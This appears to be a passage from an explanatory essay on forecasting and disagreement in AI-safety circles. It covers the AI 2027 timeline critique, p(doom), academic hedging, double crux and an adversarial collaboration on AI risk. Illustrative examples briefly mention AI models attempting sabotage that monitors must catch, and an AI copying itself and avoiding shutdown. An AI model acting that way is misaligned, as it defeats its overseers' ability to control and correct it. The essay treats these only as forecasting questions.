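The curve reaches infinity in under four years wherever it starts, even if today's AI could only manage tasks that take a nanosecond. The authors had also treated the 10% as certain. titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite task length and the other reached a task length of a few months.

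titotal found more ordinary mistakes as well. The model implied that AI research was going 66% faster than in 2022, though one of its makers had put the contribution of AI tools at 3% to 30%. A curve that the authors had shared as a picture of the forecast did not come from the model. The write-up described fitting a curve to a benchmark, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

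Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal posted it. He and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments, admitted several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They first wrote that the criticisms would not move their overall median date much, but Lifland later edited the comment to say they might.

The fuller *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that fixing the errors titotal directly identified delayed the median by about nine months. Together with fixes prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the authors' own, these corrections moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

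The group did not concede every point. It now thinks it should have put more weight on each doubling in task length taking less time than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have no limit on this measure. titotal thinks that argument is weak and that the shape of the curve remains arbitrary. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moves the forecast dates slightly earlier again.

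titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts is good evidence that explicit numbers can invite useful correction. A critic cannot recalculate a claim that superhuman coders may come "fairly soon". In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi says that posting a wrong answer at length is how one gets criticism this careful. But the correction depended mostly on the published code and assumptions. If the forecast had given only "August 2027", titotal could have disagreed with it but could not have found the bug.

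The case is also good evidence of false precision. A median stated to the month looks like a measurement, yet corrections to the model moved it by 27 months. titotal worried that casual readers would assume the graphs were based on solid data.

One commenter distinguished an extrapolated trend from a set of functions that agreed with the authors' intuitions. Both can be useful, but they are different kinds of evidence. Lifland accepted that readers could have got the wrong impression, and considered adding a prominent disclaimer about the judgement involved. He hesitated because it might lead "non-rationalists" to dismiss a forecast he considered informative, and he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. His worry suggests that readers interpret the same number differently. People used to forecasts on LessWrong may assume that the inputs are partly guesses, while others see a computer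 simulation.

### Can a guess be a probability?

titotal's broader objection is that people should not base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good fit with data. Probabilities of AI catastrophe are more exposed to this objection than the coder forecast. A weather forecaster can count how often it rained after similar days, and an engineer can calculate the risk of a bridge failing from tested theory. Nobody has a set of past civilisations that built superhuman AI, or a tested theory of what such systems would do. That leaves personal judgement, and no one has a record of judging such events. On this view, "15%" turns a feeling into something that looks like a measurement.

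The usual reply is that people who use vague words are making the same guess without stating it. Lifland's example in the *Response* is the decision whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. If AI is about to transform the economy, the degree is a worse investment. A student who ignores AI as too speculative in effect assumes that the change is far off, while one who avoids long commitments because the future is uncertain assumes that it may be near. Lifland would rather state a probability, even an intuitive one, so that people can argue with it.

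That reply shows that decisions depend on beliefs about AI, but not that those beliefs are precise. Suppose the student would skip law school only if the chance of upheaval before graduation were above 25%. Enrolling shows that they think the chance is lower, but their estimate could be 2% or 20%. "About 10%" is more precise than the decision requires. A range such as "between 2% and 20%" would better reflect what the student knows and would still settle the choice.

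titotal recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agrees but points out that the advice needs filling in. Someone who thinks advanced AI equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years should act differently from someone who gives even a little weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies. One reader of the *Response* suggested a more formal approach: consider a whole set of plausible probabilities and choose the plan whose worst result across the set is best. The same reader still thought it better to build a model than not, because a model can narrow the set.

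*The practical value of flawed models*, a LessWrong reply to titotal, praises the technical analysis but argues that titotal is much too confident in the philosophical conclusion. The disagreement is largely about what people would use instead of a flawed model. Such a model is worth consulting if it improves on the intuition they would otherwise follow, but harmful if it makes them more confident in that intuition.

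### p(doom)

The best-known stated probability in AI safety is p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Outside technical writing, people often give it as a percentage without saying what counts as doom, by when it would happen, or what the estimate is conditional on. Each of these can change the number severalfold.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will build superhuman AI this century. If that happens, she thinks there is a 25% chance that people will permanently lose control of it, and if they do, a 50% chance that everyone will die. Her p(doom) is 20% if "doom" means losing control of AI built this century, 25% if it means the same thing but the question assumes that superhuman AI is built, and 10% if it means extinction. Someone comparing her 10% with a colleague's 25% might think they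 disagree even if their views are identical.

A p(doom) estimate is nearly impossible to score. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score it. If the forecast has a deadline and the catastrophe does not happen by then, a person who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 90% gets 0.81, but the deadline may be decades away. Survival would also do little to distinguish between closer forecasts, since it is only 1.125 times as likely under a forecast of 10% as under one of 20% (0.90 ÷ 0.80).

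Betting does not solve the problem, because a winner needs time to spend the money. When Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for bets, they wanted claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make surprising predictions. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve before what Christiano called "the end of days". Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth and to pay Yudkowsky once the end looked near, but he found the arrangement unsatisfying. That leaves testing forecasts of earlier events on which the two views disagree, such as the Olympiad medal, though each test settles little.

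A rough p(doom) can still be useful. A government deciding whether to regulate AI, or a graduate choosing a career, cares a great deal whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten, but seldom whether it is 10% or 15%. A listener can also use the number to decide quickly whether to start by discussing why anyone worries about AI or which safety plan might work.

People also use p(doom) to gauge one another's views on AI risk. "What's your p(doom)?" can be an opening question between strangers, and the answer suggests whether someone is closer to Yudkowsky, who expects disaster by default, or to people who consider the subject science fiction. The answer is an unreliable guide, because two people who both say 20% may disagree about when AI will become dangerous, why, and what to do about it. Someone who declines to give a number may be mistaken for an outsider when they only doubt that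 they have one worth giving.

Using p(doom) to place people socially also affects which number they give. A scoring rule makes honesty the best policy because forecasters expect to be scored. A p(doom) will probably never be scored, but listeners react to it immediately. Someone with pessimistic friends may be embarrassed to say 2%, and someone at a company that builds AI may be embarrassed to say 60%. This doesn't prove that people misreport their beliefs, but a listener can't tell from the number alone whether they do.

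The researcher in the example could give a more careful answer. She could say that she puts the chance of people permanently losing control of AI by 2100 at 20%, that most of this comes from the 25% chance she gives to losing control once superhuman AI exists, and that she would not be surprised if another year's work moved her estimate to 10% or 35%. Nobody could score this forecast soon either, but a colleague could ask where the 25% came from.

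## Hedging in scientific papers compared with explicit confidence markers

Researchers who write for journals mostly express doubt inside the sentence, with hedges such as "may", "suggests" and "possibly". They seldom put an epistemic status above a paper or a probability on an interpretation. Lakoff introduced "hedge" as a linguistic term in 1972 for "words whose job it is to make things more or less fuzzy". Hyland's *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) defines hedges more broadly, as any wording that shows a writer is not fully committed to a claim or does not want to state that commitment categorically.

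Boosters, such as "definitely", "clearly" and "prove", strengthen a claim. Hyland argues in *Disciplines and Discourses* that writers also use them to show solidarity with readers, because people tend to support ideas that are likely to be accepted. A booster can therefore reflect what a writer's colleagues already believe as well as how strong the evidence is.

Papers do report numerical uncertainty, as p-values and confidence intervals. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (Shao and Sourati, 2025) calls this objective uncertainty, because other people can derive the figures without knowing anything about the scientists, and contrasts it with the subjective uncertainty in the scientists' wording. A forum author's "70%" expresses a personal judgement, although it looks like objective uncertainty.

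### Three jobs in one sentence

Hyland describes three reasons for hedging. The first is accuracy. If nobody has ruled out other causes, "X may cause Y" describes the state of knowledge better than "X causes Y". The second is self-protection. Academics build their reputations by making the strongest claims their evidence allows, and a hedge limits the damage if a claim turns out to be wrong. The third is courtesy towards readers, whose agreement the writer needs. Flat assertions leave readers nothing to contribute, so writers use phrases like "we suggest" to present a claim as one position that colleagues are free to dispute.

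Myers, who studied articles by molecular geneticists, explained hedging as a courtesy to other researchers, because anyone who makes a new claim is asking the whole field for credit and restricting what rivals can do next. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, quote Myers's remark that a sentence that looks like a claim but has no hedge is "probably not a statement of new knowledge", and point out that the remark itself contains a hedge.

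A sentence Hyland quotes from a marketing article shows all three jobs. The article states, "Although further research is needed, we suspect" that the type of new product used in the study "may have contributed to this result".

- Accuracy: "may have contributed" fits an explanation that they have not tested, and allows for other causes.
- Self-protection: if a later study shows that the product made no difference, they can point out that they only suspected it and asked for more research.
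- Courtesy: "we suspect" presents the explanation as their own opinion, so a reader can disagree without calling the paper wrong.

Hyland warns that it is often impossible to assign a hedge a single motive, and "suspect" fits all three here.

A forum author might write the same thing like this:

> Epistemic status: one study with one new product. I thought of this explanation after seeing the result and haven't tested it. I'm about 65% confident that the effect would be less than half as large with a product people already know.

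This version is easier to check because someone can repeat the study with a familiar product and compare the effects. But the 65% and the threshold of half are invented. A writer who says that something "may have contributed" could be 30% or 90% sure, and could have a large or a small contribution in mind.

A forum author who gives a number still has some protection if the forecast fails, but can't later claim to have meant something weaker. The number does little to make the claim more polite. "I'm about 65% confident" presents the claim as personal, much as "we suspect" does, though readers who aren't used to such figures may find it more self-assured.

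Courtesy also makes it risky to translate hedges into probabilities. When Watson and Crick introduced the double helix in 1953, they wrote, "We wish to suggest a structure". Choi and colleagues ask whether the pair meant to be modest. If "suggest" was only good manners, a reader who took it to mean a probability of 60% would badly underestimate their confidence.

### How often researchers hedge

Hyland counted hedges in 56 articles from eight disciplines, totaling about 330,000 words. The articles averaged 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, or about 85 per paper. The most common were "may", "would" and "possible". The table combines these counts with Hyland's figures for boosters, which come from a larger collection of 240 articles in the same disciplines.

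| Discipline | Hedges per paper | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 136.3 | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Philosophy | 137.3 | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| Applied linguistics | 114.3 | 18.0 | 6.2 |
| Biology | 78.9 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Sociology | 96.3 | 13.3 | 5.1 |
| Physics | 36.0 | 9.6 | 6.0 |

Of the other two disciplines, mechanical and electrical engineering, one had 8.2 hedges per 1,000 words and the other 9.6, but Hyland's two publications differ on which was higher. The later publication's hedge frequencies for the 240 articles match the earlier ones to the decimal place in five of the eight disciplines, so they are probably not an independent count.

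A philosophy paper contains almost four times as many hedges as a physics paper, but only about twice as many per 1,000 words, because philosophy papers are longer. Philosophers also use the most boosters, so frequent hedging does not mean that they lack conviction. They qualify some claims and insist on others, which counting only hedges or only boosters would miss.

Hyland attributes the differences to how much writers and readers already share. Physicists often work on the same problems as their readers and use methods their readers trust. Philosophers and social scientists have fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim, so they have to argue for their interpretations and anticipate objections. If that is right, alignment posts that forecast the behaviour of future AI systems should contain more hedges than posts that report an experiment.

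Writers also hedge new claims more than settled ones. Hyland compared research articles with university textbooks in the same three disciplines and found that hedges were almost three times as common in the articles. Textbook authors mostly present what their field has already accepted. Forum authors usually write about claims that their field has not accepted, so they have reason to hedge whether or not their community values doubt.

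Disciplines also differ in whether writers present doubt as their own. Scientists and engineers tend to write "the data suggest", which hides the fact that a person has made a judgement, while philosophers and social scientists more often write "I believe" or "we suspect". A physicist told Hyland that researchers do make decisions about their findings, but that it is more convincing to tie these closely to the results. Forum authors who write "I'm 70% confident" are closer to the philosophers, because they make it obvious that the judgement is their own.

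The interviews also show why a confident style is poor evidence of confidence. A sociologist described "building a façade of authority" in published work and added, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". A biologist said that colleagues discourage people from committing themselves too firmly, because the work may then not get published. The sociologist may sound surer than they are, and the biologists less sure, because each has learned what their field expects. Academic hedging is therefore also partly a sign of belonging to a discipline. Hyland similarly argues that words such as "I" and "we" show readers that the writer belongs to their discipline.

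### Is hedging in decline?

Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, counted hedges in research articles published in *Science* between 1997 and 2021. The rate fell by about 42%, from 115.8 to 67.42 per 10,000 words, according to OncoDaily's *Bold Claims and Lost Nuances* (2024), a repost of *Science*'s news story about the study.

Yao and colleagues suggest that authors hedge less to promote their work, and report that hedging fell as the language of papers became more positive. That is weak evidence for a motive, because any two things that change steadily over 25 years will be correlated. An editor at *Science* also pointed out that the study covered only the Research Article format, and that the journal's use of this format had changed over the period. Some of the drop may therefore come from a change in the kind of paper counted.

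Yang and Guo, in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, looked further back, at 240 articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020 in education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. They report a significant overall decrease in the combined use of hedges and boosters. This fits better with researchers commenting less on their own certainty in either direction than with researchers making bolder claims, since we would expect bolder claims to bring more boosters along with fewer hedges.

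Shao and Sourati found no general decline in expressed doubt. They used a language model to rate the certainty of concluding sentences in roughly 24 million abstracts from ten fields, and scored each abstract by its least certain sentence. In physics, computing and engineering, certainty has been roughly flat for about 40 years. It rose slowly in the social sciences after 1980 but fell substantially in biology after 1970, and biologists now express the least certainty of the ten fields. The trend in *Science* may be real, but it does not represent scientific papers as a whole.

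The same study found that in most fields, authors at Western institutions expressed less certainty than authors elsewhere, although physics papers from China were about as tentative as Western ones. Researchers in different countries may have learned different conventions, so they could word the same degree of confidence differently.

### Doubt without a hedge

The studies that count words all assume that more hedges mean more doubt. Pei and Jurgens (2021) tested this assumption in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*. They had trained annotators read about 2,200 scientific findings from news stories and abstracts and rate how certain each one sounded on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a sentence was only moderately correlated with its rating (r = 0.55), accounting for about 30% of the variation in ratings.

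The figure could be lower in ordinary text, because Pei and Jurgens chose their first 1,000 findings so that half contained a hedge, to get a better spread of certainty. They also trained a simple statistical model to predict the ratings from how often each hedge word appeared. On new sentences, its predictions were unrelated to the ratings (r = −0.02), while a model that used all the words reached 0.55.

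One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses strong doubt about causation but contains no hedge, so a list of hedges would miss it. Its author is certain that the field does not know the answer. People can also express doubt by describing a small sample, a failed replication or a result that may apply only to mice, without using a word such as "may".

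*Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error, which is to read a word as the author's doubt when it isn't. The same word can express doubt in one sentence and not in another, and the doubt may be someone else's. An author who writes that an earlier team thought a drug "might" work is reporting that team's doubt, perhaps before refuting their claim. Ningrum and colleagues built a program that looks at sentence patterns and checks whose uncertainty a sentence describes. It was more accurate than the large language models they compared it with, but still mislabelled about one sentence in five (accuracy 0.808).

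A sentence can also be certain in one respect and uncertain in another. Pei and Jurgens distinguish six aspects of certainty:

- the number reported
- the extent of an effect
- the probability that something is true or will happen
- the conditions under which a finding holds
- the authors' own conviction, as in "we suspect" or "we conclude"
- what people should do about the finding

Doubt about a probability or a recommendation made a sentence sound much less certain overall, while doubt about a number or an extent made little difference. The study's example, a vaccine that works 76% of the time, gives a precise number for an uncertain outcome, as does a forum forecast of 70%. Readers may focus on how exact the figure is and forget how much doubt it expresses.

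### How readers respond

Readers often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Pei and Jurgens trained their annotators for an hour, kept those who agreed well with a reference set, and held further rounds of practice and discussion. Agreement between their ratings was still 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. An earlier study of certainty in news stories reached 0.41 on a roughly comparable measure. When two annotators labeled sentences as certain or uncertain for Choi and colleagues, they disagreed about a statement that cassava production had increased "more than threefold", with one taking "more than" as a sign of uncertainty. Blog readers have no training or written rules for interpreting hedges, so they probably disagree more.

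A percentage removes part of this disagreement, because everyone who reads "70%" gets the same figure. Pei and Jurgens cite research by Budescu and colleagues on climate change, and other work on health, to support the view that numbers are the best way to help people understand a finding. They also say that how to present numbers well is still an unsolved problem. Readers may agree on what 70% means and still disagree about which event it applies to, as the arguments over p(doom) show.

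Many scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Studies of this have had mixed results. Shao and Sourati cite research in which high uncertainty reduced trust and slowed the spread of findings on social media. They also cite a suggestion that very high certainty can damage an author's reputation, so an author who wants to be trusted cannot simply remove every caveat.

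Tentative language does not seem to stop researchers from taking an interest in a paper. In Shao and Sourati's data, by the mid-2010s papers with less certain abstracts tended to receive more citations in all ten fields, though the association has weakened since. Among papers from 2017, those mentioned on Twitter were less certain on average than those that were not. The number of mentions had no consistent relationship with certainty across fields. More certain papers got more mentions in mathematics and chemistry, and fewer in economics. These are correlations, and the wording may not be the cause. For example, researchers working on a new and exciting question may have good reasons both to hedge and to expect citations.

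The evidence is mixed for another common belief, that journalists strip out scientists' caveats. Fahnestock showed this in a small study that compared scientific reports with popular accounts of the same research. But when Pei and Jurgens had their model rate 6,586 findings in abstracts and the matching descriptions in the news, the news versions were less certain on average. Choi and colleagues also found more uncertain sentences in newspaper articles about genetically modified crops (28%) than in scientific abstracts (20%), but they labelled fewer than 80 sentences from each source and the difference was not statistically significant. Abstracts may sound more certain partly because authors have little room there for the doubts they discuss later in the paper.

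Research on scientific papers and newspapers is only indirect evidence about the forums. Unlike newspaper readers, regular LessWrong readers are used to stated probabilities and can ask an author in the comments what a phrase meant. The forums may also attract people who already like numbers, so the results of an experiment on the general public might not apply to them.

Nobody appears to have published a corpus study that counts hedges, boosters and stated probabilities on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Such a study could test whether authors who use an epistemic status hedge less in the text below it, as Gwern's style guide intends, or whether cautious authors use an epistemic status and still hedge throughout. It should compare posts on similar subjects, because Hyland's figures suggest that philosophical posts will contain more hedges than technical ones, with or without an epistemic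 status. It would also need human readers to judge a sample, since Pei and Jurgens's results show how much a word count would miss.

### Marking one claim or a whole post

A hedge appears next to the claim it qualifies, so an author can write "proves" in one sentence and "may" in the next. But hedges are vague. Confidence headers and stated probabilities are explicit, but a header often covers a whole post, and authors who give probabilities usually give them only for one or two main claims. Readers then have to guess how confident the author is in the other claims.

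Authors of scientific papers hedge the same finding more in some sections than in others. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. It covered about 14,000 articles from eight journals of one publisher. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, authors stated the result most cautiously in the discussion, so someone who reads only the abstract gets a more confident version of it.

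Thelwall did not check the ratings against human judgements, because the study was about how AI systems interpret papers. People might see smaller differences, or none. But if they see the same pattern, an epistemic status has an advantage over a careful discussion section, because people who stop reading early will still see it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a formal system that combines features of hedges and explicit markers by attaching ordinary words with fixed meanings to individual findings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "virtually certain" at least 99%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. Gwern's scale of confidence words is similar but simpler.

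The panel also rates confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on the quality and amount of the evidence and how far it agrees. Forum headers often mix probability with this kind of confidence, so "fairly confident" can mean either that a claim is probably true or that the author has good grounds for whatever probability they give it.

The IPCC's "likely" covers both 67% and 95%, so it is less informative than a forum author's "about 70%". A reader who has not seen the definition may also take "likely" in its everyday sense, which varies from person to person. Writing the percentage beside the word would help with both problems.

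Forum authors could more easily borrow the practice of stating likelihood and confidence separately. Suppose one researcher tests two small models and gives a 70% chance that a method for finding sabotage in code will fail on the next generation of models. Another gives the same 70% after testing twenty models of increasing size. If the first adds "low confidence" and the second "high confidence", a reader can tell which forecast one more experiment is likely to change.

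## Cruxes and the double crux method

A crux for a claim is another belief that, if reversed, would change a person's mind about the claim. Suppose someone thinks schools should require uniforms, and their only reason is that they believe uniforms reduce bullying. If they learned that uniforms have no effect on bullying, they would no longer support the requirement, so the belief about bullying is their crux.

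More exactly, B is a crux for A if a person's credence in A would fall on one side of some threshold if B were true and on the other side if B were false. The threshold is usually 50% for a question of fact, but it can be much lower for a decision. For example, a company might cancel the release of an AI system over a 5% chance of disaster.

A crux may also be a premise, a piece of evidence or a point of disagreement, but many of these are not cruxes:

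- A premise is a step in an argument. Someone with three independent arguments for a conclusion can give up a premise of one and still believe the conclusion.
- A piece of evidence makes a claim more or less probable, but it may only move someone from 80% to 75%.
- A point of disagreement may not matter to the main question. Two people can argue for an hour about a date or a definition that would change neither person's conclusion.

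### How two people look for a double crux

A double crux is a belief on which two people disagree and which is a crux for both of them. The name also refers to CFAR's method of searching for one. Duncan Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director, explained the method on LessWrong in 2017. Sabien's *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. One person may believe A while the other rejects it, or one may be 60% confident and the other 90%.
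2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing a test case. Instead of debating whether you should be more outgoing, ask whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list the beliefs that would change their mind and then compare lists, or they can suggest cruxes aloud as they talk.
4. Check the result. Both people imagine that B is true, then that it is false, and notice whether they would really change their minds about A.
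5. Repeat. B may depend on a further belief, C, and the pair can continue until they reach something they can look up or test.

In the strict form of the method, the pair have succeeded when they both accept that A is true if B is true, and false if B is false. They may still disagree about B, but B can be much easier to check than A. For example, it is easier to study how school uniforms affect bullying than to settle directly whether schools should have them.

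Sabien contrasts double crux with arguing to win, where people have a reason to conceal what their beliefs depend on. Someone might hide their crux in a list of eleven supporting points and let an opponent waste time on the other ten. Each person knows their own reasons best, so two people who both want the right answer can save effort by telling each other which reasons their beliefs depend on.

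### A clean double crux and a case without one

Suppose two alignment researchers disagree about whether monitoring will catch most sabotage attempts by the next generation of AI models. Dina thinks it probably will, and Emil thinks it probably won't. As they talk, they discover that they make different assumptions about whether the models will still reason in text that a monitor can read.

| | Dina | Emil |
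|---|---|---|
| Reasoning will be readable | 90% | 20% |
| Monitoring will work if reasoning is readable | 85% | 80% |
| Monitoring will work if it is not | 15% | 10% |
| Monitoring will work, overall | 78% | 24% |

Dina's overall figure follows from her other estimates, 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and Emil's from his, 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24. These figures are 54 points apart, but they would be only 5 points apart if Dina and Emil knew whether the reasoning would be readable, whatever the answer. They can therefore stop arguing about monitoring and find out how developers plan to train the models.

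Dina and Emil may also disagree about how often models will attempt sabotage, but that is not a crux here because they are asking what share of attempts monitoring will catch. If Emil gave monitoring only a 30% chance of working even with readable reasoning, readability would be a crux for Dina but not for him.

Many disagreements are harder to reduce to a single crux. Suppose Dina and Emil now disagree about whether alignment research will keep pace with AI capabilities over the next ten years. Dina starts from even odds and has five independent reasons for optimism, such as growing budgets and better tools for studying models. Each reason multiplies the odds by 1.5, so her final odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1 (a probability of 88%).

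If Emil convinces her that one of the reasons is worthless, she drops to 84%. If he convinces her that it counts just as strongly in the other direction, she drops to 77%. He would have to reverse three of the five to get her below 50%. Dina has no single crux, although she is being reasonable and Emil can change her mind a little at a time. She can help him most by telling him that she has five reasons of about equal weight.

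### Are double cruxes rare?

In October 2017, Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued that cruxes are rare in most serious disagreements because reasonable people weigh many considerations on complicated subjects, and that cruxes shared by both sides are rarer still. For example, an atheist who stops believing that suffering is good evidence against God may remain an atheist for other reasons. Lewis had also bet money against Carl Shulman on whether MIRI was doing good research. He expected to change his own mind if he lost, but saw no reason why Shulman should change his mind if Lewis won.

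Lewis also showed that, under the strict definition, someone who would certainly give up A on learning that B is false cannot consistently be more confident of A than of B. His example was a person who is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad, and whose supposed crux is a 60% belief that it would cause a recession. This person sees a 40% chance of no recession, in which case they would give up the view that the tax rise is bad, so they can be at most 60% sure of that view. Lewis offered odds of five to one that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would break this rule.

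A crux in the looser, threshold sense can break the rule without any inconsistency. Someone might be 95% sure that the tax rise is bad if it causes a recession and 30% sure if it doesn't, which makes them 69% sure overall. But if the threshold is 50%, the person in Lewis's example has no crux even in that sense. To be 90% sure overall, they must be at least 75% sure that the tax rise is bad without a recession, so they would keep their opinion even though the recession is a strong consideration for them.

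Lewis thought the benefits people reported from double crux came from cooperation, curiosity and willingness to change one's mind, which the method requires but which predate it. He preferred the way the good philosophers he knew handled disagreement. Each side offers its strongest considerations, starting with those that matter most and that a conversation might change. They stop when they would learn more from reading. Two people debating euthanasia may have a double crux in their moral theories, but they discuss something else because neither is likely to abandon a whole theory in one conversation.

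A reader of Sabien described a discussion in which several rationalists used double crux on a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly. None of them had studied the subject, but they searched their own beliefs for a crux instead of reading a textbook.

Eli Tyre, who developed CFAR's class on finding cruxes, agreed that double crux was hard to use and that a crux for one person was often enough to make progress. But he thought cruxes were more common than Lewis did, because many reasons can depend on one assumption that nobody has noticed. For example, someone may have many reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but they are all irrelevant if that person is on the Moon. In a real conversation about open borders, the hidden assumption was that opening them would hardly increase immigration to the United States. The pair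 settled whether this was true using published statistics and a rough calculation.

CFAR also replied that looking for cruxes may be the easiest way to get people to practise the virtues Lewis admired, because telling them to be curious and cooperative works less well. Its evidence for this was mostly its instructors' impressions and the opinions of workshop participants, about half of whom reported finding a double crux. Lewis answered that people who have paid for a course tend to speak well of it, and that rationalists would dismiss the same evidence from a chiropractor. He was right that this evidence is too weak to show that double crux works better than ordinary friendly discussion. Sabien calls the method "preliminary/tentative" in an epistemic status note and admits that it has not been formally studied.

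Dan, who also worked at CFAR, made a more modest claim. He listed six disagreements that suit the method, including ones about whether to revive LessWrong or build a new site, whether a start-up should put most of its effort into its product, and whether two housemates should have music at their dinner party. In each case, the people will act on the answer and want the result to be good. Each is one of the other's best available sources of information, and neither has worked out in detail why they hold their view.

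Dan's list partly reconciles the two sides. Lewis's main examples were old public controversies with large literatures, and people have had years to collect reasons. Housemates planning a party may well find that their disagreement depends entirely on whether the guests want to talk or dance. Disputes about AI catastrophe resemble Dan's cases in that people act on their conclusions, but, as in Lewis's examples, the leading participants have spent years working out and publishing their reasons.

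### Why the method stayed close to CFAR

Raemon (2017) wrote in *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* that the technique had not caught on as well as it should have and had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR. One problem was finding suitable disagreements. People at local meetups tended to agree already, to find that they did not hold their opinions very strongly, or to differ over deep moral intuitions that facts could not settle. People online disagreed constantly but did not trust one another enough to admit what would change their minds.

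Some pairs also disagreed about how to judge what is true, so each crux led to a more basic one until they were debating the theory of knowledge. Raemon suspected that this had happened in the long argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which neither had won. One commenter had twice tried to discuss a practical question and ended up debating how to add up different people's welfare, even though both participants were utilitarians. Another considered this a success because the pair had at least learned where they disagreed.

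Raemon gave a long list of skills the method requires, including noticing one's own defensiveness, letting the other person change their mind without losing face, and turning vague beliefs into predictions. He said the length of the list mattered more than its contents. Each person needs most of these skills and has to trust that the other has them too. This requirement also strengthens Lewis's objection, because two people with all those skills would probably have a good conversation with any method.

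Several commenters asked for a complete public example. Sarah Constantin had held a double crux conversation in front of an audience, but her write-up only summarised the results. One audience member said that the two speakers could have changed each other's minds without discussing the points that mattered to that audience member. Others pointed out that honest cruxes can be embarrassing or easy to misread, and that hostile readers may hold a public change of mind against someone.

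These difficulties help explain why forum authors took up the word more readily than the method. An author can name a personal crux in one sentence and leave readers to respond, but finding a double crux takes a willing partner and perhaps hours of conversation, and the result may interest only the two participants. Raemon suggested that people in a heated dispute talk privately and then publish a short note, approved by both, on what they had agreed. LessWrong users still advertised double crux meetups in 2022 and 2023, and one announced a double crux bot in January 2024.

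### Eight weeks spent looking for cruxes about AI

The closest thing to a test of crux-finding on AI risk is an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

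The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts in fields related to the risks. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated on a private forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view before proposing cruxes.

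| Median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Argument contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because AI risk had begun to get attention from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding also does not seem to be the main reason the gap stayed so wide, because in a final survey each group described the other's arguments much as the other group did.

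The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that people could confirm or rule out by 2030. The organisers turned the 33 most promising into quick forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

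They scored the questions in two ways. "Value of information" measures how much the answer is expected to change one person's belief, and "value of discrimination" measures how much it is expected to change the gap between two people's beliefs. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might give an event a 20% chance, and expect to move to 6.2% if it happened and to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, should be 25% (0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7), because someone who expected the answer to raise or lower their estimate on average should already have changed it.

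The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%. For Dina and Emil, learning whether the models' reasoning was readable would close 49 of the 54 points between them, or about 90%.

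These results support Lewis on the dispute about AI catastrophe. The two groups also had mostly different cruxes, as he would have expected. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power. Much-discussed topics such as AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both groups. One highly informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030, which shows whom participants trust but not what those peers would have learned.

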